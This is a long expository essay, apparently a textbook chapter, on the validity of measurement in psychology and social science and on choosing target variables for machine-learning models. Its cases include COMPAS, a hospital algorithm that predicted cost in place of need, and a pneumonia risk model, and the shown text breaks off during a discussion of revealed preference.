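Michael Kane made this judgement easier by having test users write down their argument. For example, a university that admits students based on an essay has to mark the essay, infer from the mark how the applicant would write on other topics, infer from that how she would write in her courses, and then decide whether to admit her. Each step has its own assumptions and needs its own evidence.

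Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, thought the notion of validity had grown far too broad. They call a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. By this definition, a thermometer is valid because differences in temperature cause differences in the height of the mercury, whatever anyone believes about the readings or does with them. They therefore think researchers should study how the attribute produces the answers and spend less effort correlating it with other attributes.

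A company might use a timed test of English comprehension to hire call centre staff. The test could fail in a different way under each of the four accounts.

| Account | What would count as failure |
|---|---|
| Cronbach and Meehl | The scores do not relate to years of study, reading habits and other English tests as the theory of comprehension predicts |
| Messick | The test leaves out part of comprehension, such as following speech, or the time limit rewards speed, and the company turns away competent applicants as a result |
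| Kane | A step in the company's argument lacks support, such as the step from reading well to dealing well with callers |
| Borsboom | Comprehension is not a real attribute, or differences in it do not cause the differences in scores |

The test could satisfy Borsboom's definition and fail Kane's, if comprehension does cause the scores but has little to do with calming an angry customer. (A developer who gives the same questions to a language model as a benchmark can fail in all four ways too.)

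Borsboom's main complaint about the other accounts is that they tie validity to the current state of the evidence. In *The end of construct validity*, Borsboom, Cramer and colleagues (2011) argue that this is absurd, because measurements of phlogiston would have been valid while chemists had good reason to believe in it and invalid once they gave it up, though nothing about the apparatus had changed. The complaint is fair as a point about what the word "validity" means. But a company choosing a test can't check directly whether comprehension causes the scores. It has to rely on evidence, and for that it needs something like Cronbach and Meehl's network or Kane's chain of steps.

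The causal definition also leaves it unclear where the cause acts. Most evidence about psychological attributes comes from comparing people with one another. Intelligence might explain why Ann outscores Ben without being anything that operates in Ann's head when she picks an answer. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objects that an unobserved variable can be a cause only if it acts within each person. *What is causal about individual differences?* (Borsboom, 2015) continues that exchange.

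Messick's account explicitly includes ethical judgements, and Kane's includes them at the step from score to decision. Borsboom and his colleagues treat them as questions about when to use a test, which they separate from the question of what it measures. But all four accounts require someone to have defined the construct. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean overt assault and another includes repressed hostility. The evidence that convinces the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not.

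### Choosing and defining the construct

Even defenders of the value-free ideal let values guide the choice of what to measure. The role of values in definitions is more contentious. Cartwright and Runhardt's main example is the definition of civil war. When they wrote, both the Syrian government and its opponents denied that their country was in a civil war. The government preferred the term "terrorism" and the opposition preferred "massacre", and each expected other countries to respond differently if the conflict was considered a civil war.

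The most common definition of civil war among scholars requires fighting inside the country, active participation by the government, a minimum number of deaths, and real resistance. Real resistance might mean that the opposition causes at least 5 per cent of the deaths, or kills at least a hundred people on the government side. A researcher who accepts this definition still has to decide whether to count civilians, or people who died because the fighting had wrecked the water supply.

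Both purpose and evidence shape these choices. A researcher who wants to prevent armed conflict may need a different category from one who wants to stop soldiers spreading HIV through rape. Scholars who used the common definition of civil war found little or no correlation between it and ethnic diversity, which contradicted many case studies. The political scientist Nicholas Sambanis then defined a narrower category, ethnic civil war, and reported that diversity does raise its probability. His reason for the change was scientific, since the old category lumped together conflicts with different causes. A definition can therefore depend on someone's purpose without depending on anyone's moral values.

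Cartwright and Runhardt call civil war a "Ballung" concept, after a German word for a dense cluster that the philosopher Otto Neurath used. The conflicts people call civil wars have a family resemblance but no single feature in common, and some are more like other kinds of conflict than like one another. Anyone who measures such a concept on a single scale has to drop some of its features, and researchers who drop different ones will report different results under the same name. When several aspects of poverty matter, Cartwright and Runhardt recommend representing it with a table of indicators instead of one number.

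The choice of metric can cost people money. The United States ties many pensions and veterans' benefits to its Consumer Price Index, which tracks the price of a basket of goods. A panel of experts, the Boskin commission, noticed that more people were shopping at discount stores and adjusted the index to reflect this. Many elderly people and poor veterans could not get to these stores, which are often far from town centres, so the new index put them at a disadvantage compared with people who shopped there. Finding out who shops where does not settle whose shopping should determine a pension.

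### Combining the parts

A table of indicators accurately represents a concept with varied parts, but it often doesn't produce a ranking. Suppose a ministry scores two towns from 0 to 10 on income and on health, and wants to know which is better off.

| | Income | Health | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 9 | 1 | (9 + 1) / 2 = 5 | √(9 × 1) = 3 |
| Town B | 4 | 4 | (4 + 4) / 2 = 4 | √(4 × 4) = 4 |

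Town A ranks first by the arithmetic mean and Town B by the geometric mean, although the data are the same and neither calculation is wrong. Under the arithmetic mean, a point of income always makes up for a lost point of health, whereas under the geometric mean, a point adds more when it goes to the lower score. One more point of health would raise Town A's geometric mean from 3 to about 4.2, while one more point of income would raise it only to about 3.2.

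Weights can reverse the ranking as well. If income has weight w and health has weight 1 − w, Town A's weighted arithmetic mean is

9w + 1(1 − w) = 1 + 8w,

and Town B's is 4 for any weight. Town A leads only if w is more than 3/8. A minister who thinks that health matters twice as much as income will give income a weight of 1/3 and put Town B first. Equal weights are no escape, since they amount to the judgement that the two matter equally.

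Whether evidence can settle the weights depends on how the construct relates to its parts. Borsboom (2006) distinguishes models in which a construct causes the observations from models in which the observations make up the construct. If one underlying condition caused both the incomes and the health of a town, statisticians could estimate how strongly each responds to it and weight them accordingly. But "being better off" consists partly of income and health rather than causing them, so the causal definition of validity doesn't help here. A statistician can still compute weights that capture as much of the variation between towns as possible, but these reflect which indicators vary together, not which ones matter. Surveys can show what residents would trade for better health, but the ministry would still have to decide whether to follow those preferences.

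Unlike the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean can also rank the towns differently depending on where the zeros of the scales are set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on measurement points out that something at 60 °C is not twice as hot as something at 30 °C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. If the zeros of the income and health scores were arbitrary too, the ministry could add 10 to every score without changing what the scores mean. Town A would then have 19 and 11, with a geometric mean of about 14.5, and Town B would have 14 and 14, with a geometric mean of 14, so Town A would lead by both means.

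The arithmetic mean still works after that change, but it requires the steps between scores to be equal. When people rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7, going from 5 to 6 does not obviously take the same increase in agreement as going from 6 to 7. If only the order of the scores mattered, the ministry could just as well replace 9 with 6, which would still be the highest score. Town A's arithmetic mean would then fall to 3.5, and Town B would lead.

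### Whether there is a quantity to measure

The psychologist Joel Michell thinks his colleagues have neglected this problem. A quantity such as length has an additive structure, meaning one length can be the sum of two others. In *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics*, Michell (2000) argues that only evidence can show whether an attribute has this structure. Grammar and kinship don't have it, and perhaps intelligence and extraversion don't either. He holds that psychometricians never seriously tested whether the attributes they study have it, and that a definition by the psychologist S. S. Stevens hid the omission. In 1946 Stevens defined measurement as the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules. Anyone who accepts this definition can make up a rule and claim to measure an attribute without asking whether it is a quantity.

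Michell calls psychometrics "pathological" because he thinks the discipline accepts an untested hypothesis and hides that it is untested. In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008), he adds that the usual training leaves out the mathematical theory students would need to question the hypothesis.

That theory includes a test, called double cancellation, that needs no numbers to begin with. Suppose that a person's performance on a question depends on the sum of the person's ability and the question's easiness. Ann, Ben and Cal have abilities a, b and c, and three questions have easiness x, y and z. Ann does at least as well on question y as Ben does on question x, and Ben does at least as well on question z as Cal does on question y. Then

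a + y ≥ b + x and b + z ≥ c + y.

Add the two inequalities, cancel b and y, and what remains is

a + z ≥ c + x.

Ann should therefore do at least as well on question z as Cal does on question x. If she does worse, ability and easiness do not add together as assumed.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, accept part of the charge. They agree that it applies to classical test theory, which defines a person's true score as the average over an endless series of imaginary repetitions of a test. Nobody can carry out these repetitions, so no data can contradict the theory. Borsboom and Mellenbergh also agree that many psychologists simply add up the answers to a questionnaire and declare the sum a measurement.

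But Borsboom and Mellenbergh deny that the charge applies to item response theory, the family of models that includes the Rasch model. The Rasch model is additive, because the chance of a correct answer depends only on ability minus difficulty. It also allows for careless slips and lucky guesses, which double cancellation in its original form does not. Researchers routinely test such models against data and often reject them. They can't separately test the assumption that the attribute is quantitative, because each model also assumes that the answers depend on a single attribute and follow a particular curve. Borsboom and Mellenbergh reply that scientists never test a hypothesis in isolation, as Duhem argued, and that nobody calls physics pathological for that reason. They add that an attribute can be real and quantitative even if double cancellation fails. For example, clever people might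 get a question wrong because they look for a more complicated answer than the tester had in mind.

Michell (2004) answered that the case that the models measure anything rests entirely on their weakest part, the assumed distribution of errors. If nobody ever slipped or guessed, each person would answer every question below her ability correctly and every harder one wrongly, and the results would show the order of people's abilities but not the distances between them. The distances in the Rasch model come from the slips. If Ann answers a question correctly 73 per cent of the time and Ben 50 per cent of the time, the model's curve puts them one unit apart, but a curve of a different shape would put them at a different distance.

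This objection is hard to get around. Good fit with a Rasch model is decent evidence that people can be ordered along one dimension, but much weaker evidence about the distances between them. Order is enough for choosing the ten best applicants, but not for claiming that one school's pupils gained twice as much as another's. Still, "pathological" seems too strong for a field whose theorists state the assumption openly and test it jointly with other assumptions.

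Part of the disagreement is about what "measure" means. *Validity and Truth*, by Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, examines the sentence "IQ scores measure intelligence" under three theories of measurement. If measuring means representing observed relations between people with numbers, the sentence is false, because two people with different patterns of correct answers can get the same IQ. If intelligence is defined as the true score of classical test theory, the sentence is true by definition, and so is the equivalent sentence about any other test. In latent variable theory, which explains answers by an unobserved variable, the sentence could be true or false. It is true if expected scores rise with intelligence and, among people of equal intelligence, don't depend systematically on anything else.

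Neither logic nor evidence determines which of these theories to choose. Borsboom and his colleagues therefore conclude, "much to our surprise", that Messick was right to say validity involves norms and values. This is a small concession, since a psychologist can prefer latent variables because they lead to testable models, without having any opinion about what makes a life go well.

### Deciding which errors are worse

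The argument from inductive risk gives moral values a larger role. Alexandrova traces it to the philosopher Richard Rudner in the 1950s and credits Heather Douglas with reviving it. Suppose some evidence suggests that a drug causes heart attacks. Evidence never makes this certain, so anyone who accepts or rejects the hypothesis may be wrong. How much evidence they should demand therefore depends on how bad each mistake would be.

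Let p be the probability that the drug is dangerous, M the harm of missing a real danger and F the harm of a false alarm. Issuing a warning does less expected harm than keeping quiet if (1 − p)F is less than pM, which means that

p > F / (F + M).

If a false alarm and a missed danger are equally bad, a regulator should issue the warning once the probability that the danger is real passes 50 per cent. If missing a real danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. Laboratory experiments cannot determine how much worse one mistake is than the other.

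Making a measurement involves similar decisions. When in doubt, a pathologist who has to record a blurred slide as "tumour" or "no tumour" can favour either answer, and a psychologist can set a higher or lower cutoff score for depression on a questionnaire.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject a hypothesis, because they can report its probability and let doctors and regulators weigh the harms. A surveyor does this when she states her uncertainty and leaves the farmer and the engineer to decide whether it matters. Rudner had already replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 12 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that 12 per cent is the right figure. That is true, but the scientist can also report how sure she is of the 12 per cent, and the moral stakes usually shrink at each step. Jeffrey's proposal works less well when the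 result has to be a category. A researcher who codes Syria as 1 for civil war or 0 for no civil war leaves her doubts out of the data, so no one else can see them.

### The case for value-free measurement

According to Alexandrova, some scientific claims would contain a value judgement even if scientists reported every probability in full. One of her examples is the finding that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. This is an empirical claim, because data could refute it, but to test it a researcher has to adopt a conception of well-being, and with it a view of what is good for people. Alexandrova calls a hypothesis "mixed" if it states a causal or statistical relation and the definition of at least one variable presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic judgement about that variable. (A prudential judgement concerns what is good for the person herself.) A researcher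 may make such a judgement without realising it, for example by using the customary questionnaire and so adopting the judgement of those who founded her line of research.

The best-known defence against this comes from the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who in 1961 distinguished between characterising (which Alexandrova calls "estimating") and appraising. A doctor who finds that a patient's red blood cell count is below the normal range characterises the patient as anaemic. If she also regards anaemia as bad, she appraises it. Similarly, a psychologist can estimate how far a person meets a given account of well-being without endorsing that account.

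Nagel seems to be right about every step after the definition. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only virtue matters can agree that commuters report less satisfaction with their lives. Ministers who disagree about health and income can agree that the two towns' arithmetic means are 5 and 4. A value judgement in the definition does not let researchers choose their results, and the commuters might have turned out more satisfied than everyone else.

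A defender can go further and propose that scientists drop the word "well-being" and report only on "life satisfaction". Alexandrova opposes rewriting mixed claims like this. The rewritten claim is free of values, but it no longer answers most people's question, whether commuting is bad for them. To answer that, someone has to add that life satisfaction is all or a large part of what matters. Scientists can reasonably leave that judgement to a ministry or to voters who know it is theirs to make. Often ministries and voters don't know this, because the score reaches them under the name "well-being".

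Validation cannot replace the missing argument either. Alexandrova complains in *Is Well-being a Number?* that psychologists test well-being questionnaires mostly against similar questionnaires or easily observed behaviour, and exclude philosophical reasoning about what well-being is. Questionnaires that share a conception of well-being can agree closely and all miss something important, just as Pouillet's six alcohol thermometers agreed on the wrong freezing point for mercury. A better instrument could correct the thermometers' error, but it could not settle a disagreement about what should count as doing well.

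The defence of value-free measurement therefore succeeds for a count of red blood cells, and for life satisfaction provided the result is not called well-being, but not for well-being itself or any index that combines different goods into one score of how well off people are.

Alexandrova does not think this makes the science of well-being a matter of opinion. In *Can the science of well-being be value free?* she argues that its legitimacy depends on making the value judgements openly and with the people they affect, not on finding the one true definition. She also advises researchers to check whether a result holds despite disagreement about values. If long commutes go with worse feelings, lower satisfaction and less flourishing, a ministry can act on the finding without deciding which of the three is well-being. But if parents of newborns feel worse than other people and find more meaning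 in their lives, the ministry can't tell whether they are doing badly until it has decided how much each matters.

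## From a goal to a target variable

A developer training a predictive model faces the same kind of decision as the ministry, and has to specify it precisely enough for a computer to use. A hospital may want to find the patients who most need extra care, but the model's target variable has to be a column of data with one recorded value per patient. Developers often choose this column from records that an insurer, a school or a court already keeps for other purposes.

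### Four levels from concept to score

In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) divide the path from an idea to a number into four levels, adapting a scheme by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. The background concept is everything people mean by a word. The systematised concept is an explicit definition that specifies what to observe and how the observations combine. The instrument is the procedure for making the observations, such as a classifier or instructions for human annotators. The measurements are the scores the instrument produces.

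Their main example is measuring how much a chatbot's replies demean social groups. The background concept covers every social group and every way of demeaning one. To systematise it, a team might choose three groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and search the literature for forms of demeaning language, such as comparing a group to animals or a disease. The team then counts each form separately and adds up the counts, so a reply with two comparisons to animals and one to a disease scores 3. This treats every form as equally bad, which is a choice of weights like the ministry's.

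The team builds an instrument only after that. It has to decide whether sociolinguists, members of the three groups or paid crowdworkers will do the counting. It also has to write guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and choose which replies to sample.

Separating the levels helps the team locate a fault. If the definition leaves out slurs, more careful annotators will not help, and if a bug drops one of the counts from the sum, a better definition will not help either. Separating them also lets more people take part. People with disabilities might read a one-page definition and object that it omits text that calls them "inspirational", which would be much harder for them to discover in a classifier's code.

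Wallach and colleagues think machine-learning researchers often jump from the background concept straight to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, came with only general definitions of a stereotype, so the crowdworkers who helped build them had to use their own. Workers could reasonably disagree about whether a true generalisation about a group is a stereotype. Even concepts that sound technical need a definition. Anyone who measures how much training data a model repeats has to decide whether copying 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) is enough to count or whether it takes 50.

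The labels in a dataset also come from a measuring instrument. Some developers say they already check their own instruments against such labels, but if nobody has defined the concept, a high rate of agreement shows only that two procedures give similar results.

A more practical reason for skipping the definition is that writing one is hard work. Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, tested whether a language model could draft one. They used OpenAI's o3, since superseded, to define hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy, once from a single prompt and once through a series of simulated researchers and critics. For comparison, they rewrote definitions from published papers in the same format. An expert on each concept then scored all three versions from 1 to 5. All three definitions of hate-based rhetoric scored 1 for clarity.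 For digital empathy, the single prompt's definition scored 4 for clarity, the published one 2 and the simulated researchers' 1. Only one expert scored each concept, and both experts were co-authors, so these scores can't show which method is best. They do suggest that published definitions are often too loose to measure with, although some of the looseness may come from the rewriting.

### Assumptions between a construct and the data

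Two of the same researchers, Jacobs and Wallach, had earlier applied the social scientists' distinction between a construct and its operationalisation to computer systems. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) argues that many harms attributed to unfair algorithms come from treating a recorded variable as if it were the construct it stands for.

They separate the assumptions about how the construct relates to something observable from the assumptions about how well anyone has recorded it. Suppose an agency wants to know people's socioeconomic status, s, and uses their income, i. The simplest possible model is

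s = i and î = i,

where î is the recorded income. The first equation is wrong about an artist who earns little but has inherited a fortune. The second was wrong in Universal Credit, a British benefits system that added up the wages paid into a claimant's account over one month. Human Rights Watch pointed out that a claimant with a salary of £1,000 might receive it on 30 March and again on 29 April. Both payments could fall within the same month of assessment, so the system would record a monthly income of £2,000 and cut the benefit. The system recorded each payment correctly. The mistake was to assume that wages received in a month are the wages for a month.

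Errors like these don't always cancel out. Men and women both overstate their height on dating websites, but men do so more often and by more. Averaging the heights in profiles will therefore exaggerate the difference between the sexes, however many profiles a researcher collects.

Jacobs and Wallach propose testing such assumptions with the kinds of evidence that Cronbach, Meehl and Messick developed for psychological tests. They also propose checking reliability, which is whether a measure gives similar results when the construct has not changed. Many American school districts scored teachers by the changes in their pupils' test results. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching can hardly have changed that much, so the score must have depended heavily on something else.

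Their most disputed example is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate the risk that a defendant would reoffend. Its developer, Northpointe, defined reoffending as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". This definition counts false arrests and misses crimes that lead to no arrest. A rival program that also predicts arrests would probably agree with COMPAS, but that would not be evidence that either program predicts crime.

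Journalists led by Julia Angwin reported that COMPAS wrongly scored Black defendants as high risk more often than White defendants. Northpointe replied that a high score meant the same thing for both groups, because equal shares of the high-scoring defendants went on to reoffend. Both claims can be true. Suppose the police rearrest 50 of 100 defendants in one group and 20 of 100 in another. A program flags 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second as high risk, and in each group the police rearrest 60 per cent of the people it flagged. The program has therefore wrongly flagged 20 people in the first group and 8 in the second. Those 20 are 40 per cent of the 50 people in the first group who were not rearrested, while the 8 are only 10 per cent of the 80 in the second.

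When groups have different rates of rearrest, no program that makes mistakes can give a high score the same meaning for each group and also have the same error rates for each. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that Angwin and Northpointe disagreed about what fairness is, and that the mathematics hid this dispute about values from the people it affected. That seems right, but it doesn't address the other problem. Both sides counted arrests, so neither metric will show whether the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct.

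### Predicting cost in place of need

In the 2010s, many American health systems ran programmes that gave patients with complex illnesses extra nurses and appointments. The programmes were expensive, so hospitals used commercial algorithms to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people a year. Outsiders could rarely see how the tools worked, but for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the inputs, scores and later medical records for one used at a large academic hospital.

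The study covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm calculated a risk score from the previous year's insurance claims and did not use race. The hospital automatically put forward for the programme patients above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The researchers tested whether the score was calibrated across the two groups. For a score R and an outcome Y, this means that Black and White patients with the same score have the same outcome on average:

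E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White].

When they took Y to be health, the test failed. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients with the same score also had worse diabetes, blood pressure, anaemia and kidney function. (A diagnosis requires a visit to a doctor, so the count of conditions may even understate illness among people who see doctors less.)

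The algorithm's target variable was cost, and it predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, care cost $5,147 in the following year for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. All the patients had insurance, but some had trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off work, and the researchers also point to evidence of distrust and of unequal treatment by doctors. An algorithm that predicted these costs accurately therefore had to rank Black patients below equally sick White patients.

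Cost was a reasonable target. Sicker patients cost more on average, insurers record costs carefully, and the programmes were partly meant to save money. An industry comparison of the ten most widely used algorithms also judged them by how well they predicted cost. But the same data offered other targets. The researchers trained three new models in the same way, each on a different target: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it was chronic conditions. The chronic conditions model was less effective at identifying the patients with the highest costs. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs, compared with 16.5 per cent for the total cost model's group.

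The researchers also simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the threshold from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which were not available to any algorithm in advance, so 46.5 per cent is not a forecast of the share a better label would produce.

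Doctors corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who joined the programme, and would have made up 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost with chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86 per cent on one measure. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* gives the figure as 84 per cent. The new target still did not measure who would benefit most from the programme, which was what the hospital ultimately wanted to know. The hospital assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most, and changing the target did not test that assumption.

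### When a proxy fits one group better than another

In *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) try to define this kind of error, which they call label bias, more exactly. It arises when the relationship between the proxy and the construct differs between groups. If need affects cost, cost is an unbiased proxy when knowing a person's group doesn't help predict their cost once their need is known. If need is measured by the number of chronic conditions, the hospital's data fail this test, because costs for patients with the same need differed between groups by $1,801 a year.

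Their analysis implies that a developer can introduce bias by making a model better at predicting cost. Suppose that each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of spending in group A and $1,500 in group B, and that the groups are the same size and equally ill. A model that uses only the number of conditions will predict the average, $1,750 per condition, so everyone with seven conditions gets a score of $12,250. This is wrong about cost for both groups ($14,000 for A and $10,500 for B), but it gives equally sick people the same score. If the developer then adds group membership to the model, its predictions match the recorded costs exactly. A score of $12,000 now goes to people in group A with six conditions and people in group B with eight, so people in group B have to be sicker to get the same score.

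The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied excluded race but used past costs, which can carry some of the same information.

A second proxy can expose the problem. Suppose blood test results depend on illness in the same way in both groups. If people with equal scores have different average results depending on their group, then the groups also differ in illness at that score. Equal results would be weaker evidence of equal illness, because a noisy test can hide a difference. Mhasawade and colleagues rely on causal assumptions to draw these conclusions, and nobody can check those assumptions by comparing the blood tests with true need, because the data don't record it.

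### Deaths under equal care

A target variable can mislead even when it is the right kind of quantity and is recorded correctly. In the mid-1990s Rich Caruana, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, worked with a team that wanted to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital and which to treat as outpatients. He trained a neural network on patients' records, with death as the label. The network achieved an AUC of 0.86, which means it would give a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor 86 per cent of the time.

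A different program learned readable rules from the same data, including one that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Doctors could explain this rule, because they often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them. A hospital that relied on the predictions to decide whom to admit would have sent home patients with asthma, who most needed hospital care.

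Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, uses the case to define target specification bias, a mismatch between the target variable as the labels record it and as the people making decisions define it. Doctors deciding whom to admit wanted to know how likely each patient would be to die if all of them received the same care. The labels correctly recorded who died, but under the care they actually received.

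Suppose that 15 per cent of asthmatics with pneumonia would die under ordinary care and 5 per cent under intensive care, and that doctors send nine in ten of them to intensive care, regardless of how ill they are. The death rate in the records is then

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 15% = 6%.

If the other patients all receive ordinary care and 10 per cent of them die, a perfect model will rank asthmatics as the lower-risk group, even though they would be at higher risk if both groups received the same care.

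Better labels cannot fix this. Correcting every mistaken death certificate, or adding a million more patients from the same hospital, would only make the 6 per cent more exact, because the doctors would still treat asthmatics differently. The algorithm that predicted cost could be switched to a better variable in the data, but here there isn't one. The doctors want to know asthmatics' risk of death without intensive care, which the hospital could have observed only by withholding that care from them.

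It may still be possible to infer the answer. One asthmatic in ten in the example received ordinary care, and 15 per cent of those died. But if doctors had chosen the mildest cases for ordinary care, that death rate would be too low, and we couldn't tell from the deaths alone without knowing how the doctors chose. Tal compares this with the work of metrologists, who define the second by an undisturbed caesium atom. No laboratory has such an atom, so they vary the density of the atoms in a clock, calculate what its frequency would be at zero density, and include the uncertainty of that calculation in the clock's stated uncertainty. The surveyor did something similar when she wanted the length of a hot beam at 20 °C. But she had a reliable figure for the expansion of steel, and hospitals rarely have one for the effect of intensive care on a particular kind of patient. Tal admits that methods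 for reporting this sort of uncertainty are at an early stage in machine learning.

Tal argues that accuracy should mean closeness to what the user wants to know, so a model's accuracy depends on its use. This is his answer to the objection that predictive models learn patterns in the world as it is, and that Caruana's model did so accurately. A manager forecasting how many pneumonia patients will die next winter under the hospital's present practice wants exactly the quantity in the records, so for her the rule about asthma is accurate.

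The users also have to decide what to hold equal. Equal treatment is a sensible assumption for comparing adults with and without asthma, but Tal sees little sense in allocating care to asthmatic children by the diagnosis they would have received as adults. Patients, doctors and insurers may want different things held equal. Once they settle this, he argues, fairness and accuracy no longer conflict, since moving asthmatics up the list improves both. People who define the target differently will still see a trade-off.

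### Making do with the data at hand

Measurement specialists usually advise researchers to define the construct, design an instrument and then collect the data. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena et al., 2025) argues that data scientists can rarely work this way. The data scientists interviewed for the paper started from existing data and tried out target variables until one seemed good enough. The paper calls this "bricolage", the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's word for making things from whatever is at hand.

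Fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, gave one-hour interviews in late 2023. Each described a past project and then worked through an invented one, such as predicting which students were "academically at-risk". They balanced five criteria when choosing a target: whether it was valid, how well a model could predict it, how simple it was to explain and maintain, whether it would work in other schools or clinics, and the resources it required. When a target failed one of these criteria, they used one of five strategies to change it.

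| Strategy | What the data scientist does | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Piggybacking | Reuses a target or metric from a similar project | Predicting whether a student's college grade average will exceed 3.0, because other admissions teams did |
| Composing | Combines several outcomes into one | Measuring "academic work ethic" by comparing school grades with test scores |
| Swapping | Replaces one outcome with another | Predicting kidney problems instead of heart problems in people with diabetes |
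| Bridging | Uses a cheap measure and checks it against a better one that is scarce | Using performance on an early lesson in place of a reading test |
| Refining | Adjusts the definition in small steps | Revising the rules for labelling a pet's disease 20 to 30 times with vets |

Some of the results were ingenious, but an ingenious measure isn't necessarily valid. The data scientist who measured work ethic predicted each student's grades from their test scores, then subtracted the prediction from the actual grades. A student with a predicted average of 3.4 and an actual average of 2.9 would get −0.5, which was taken as a sign of poor work ethic. While teaching a class, the data scientist noticed that students with low values were more willing to copy homework. The values also matched which students later stayed on and graduated. But a long illness, a job after school or a strict teacher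 would also lower a student's grades, and the first two might make graduation less likely too.

Swapping one target variable for another can also be risky. The data scientist in the diabetes project switched from heart problems to kidney problems because heart problems were hard to predict. Kidney problems were easier partly because the model's inputs included kidney measurements closely related to the definition of the outcome. The data scientist accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but would have worried more in a clinic.

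Several participants treated predictive performance as a fixed requirement and validity as negotiable. One used an AUC of 0.7 as the threshold for continuing a project. No participant had a comparable number for validity, which takes several kinds of evidence to judge. Guerdan and colleagues warn that a team can lower its standards a little each time it changes the target, and suggest that teams set a minimum for every criterion before they start.

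Fifteen interviews can show that these practices exist and how experienced people justify them, but not how common each one is or how often the resulting targets are valid. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional contacts, in two fields with unusual rules about data, and relied mostly on what the participants remembered. Data scientists at a social media company, with far more data and different incentives, might balance other criteria.

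Their objection to top-down advice is still serious. The participant who used an early lesson in place of a reading test did not want to test children more often, even if that were possible, because tests take time from a crowded school calendar. Advice that assumes a team is free to collect new data is of little use there. But the disagreement with Wallach and colleagues is narrower than it looks, because they too expect cost and feasibility to force a team to revise its definition. A team that lacks data can be justified in using an imperfect proxy, but it still needs to write down what the proxy stands for, because otherwise nobody can tell how imperfect it is.

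Making do also does not always work. One participant built a model to find clinic patients at risk of coeliac disease, and it predicted test results well. But only patients who already looked ill to a doctor had been tested, and the clinic wanted to use the model on everyone who came in. The team considered several workarounds, found none that was feasible and abandoned the project. The participant learned only afterwards of case-control methods, a standard tool in biostatistics that suited the problem.

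## Inferring what people want from what they do

A video platform that wants to show people what they value has no direct data on what that is. It does have clicks, viewing times and purchases, which are very easy to record and cover nearly every user. Its engineers usually choose one of these as the target variable and treat it as a measure of preference. Economists call this inference revealed preference, a term they associate with Paul Samuelson's work in the 1940s. For example, if a shopper takes a pear when she could have had an apple for the same price, they infer that she prefers the pear.

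AI developers still infer what people want from what they do. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a short-video recommender, states that feedback signals from users "directly reflect real user preferences". In a live test, training the recommender on these signals raised watch time by 0.61 per cent, slightly more than the 0.54 per cent from training on a reward model. But watch time is itself a record of behaviour, so the test couldn't show whether the signals reflect preferences.

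A click is an indication, like the reading on the surveyor's tape. The measurement outcome is "She wanted to see this", and inferring it from the click requires a theory of how people choose. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away.

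### One behaviour, many preferences

Suppose Dana eats a slice of chocolate cake every night. Her flatmate does the shopping and wants to buy what is best by Dana's own standards. At least three accounts of her preferences fit what he sees, if going without cake is worth 0 to her.

| Account of Dana | What a slice is worth to her | How she chooses | Should he buy cake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | 3 in pleasure now, −1 in harm later, 2 in total | She takes the option with the highest total | Yes |
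| Weak-willed dieter | 3 in pleasure now, −5 in harm later, −2 in total | She counts later harm at half, so a slice seems worth 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 | No |
| Contrary chooser | −2 in total | She takes the option with the lowest total | No |

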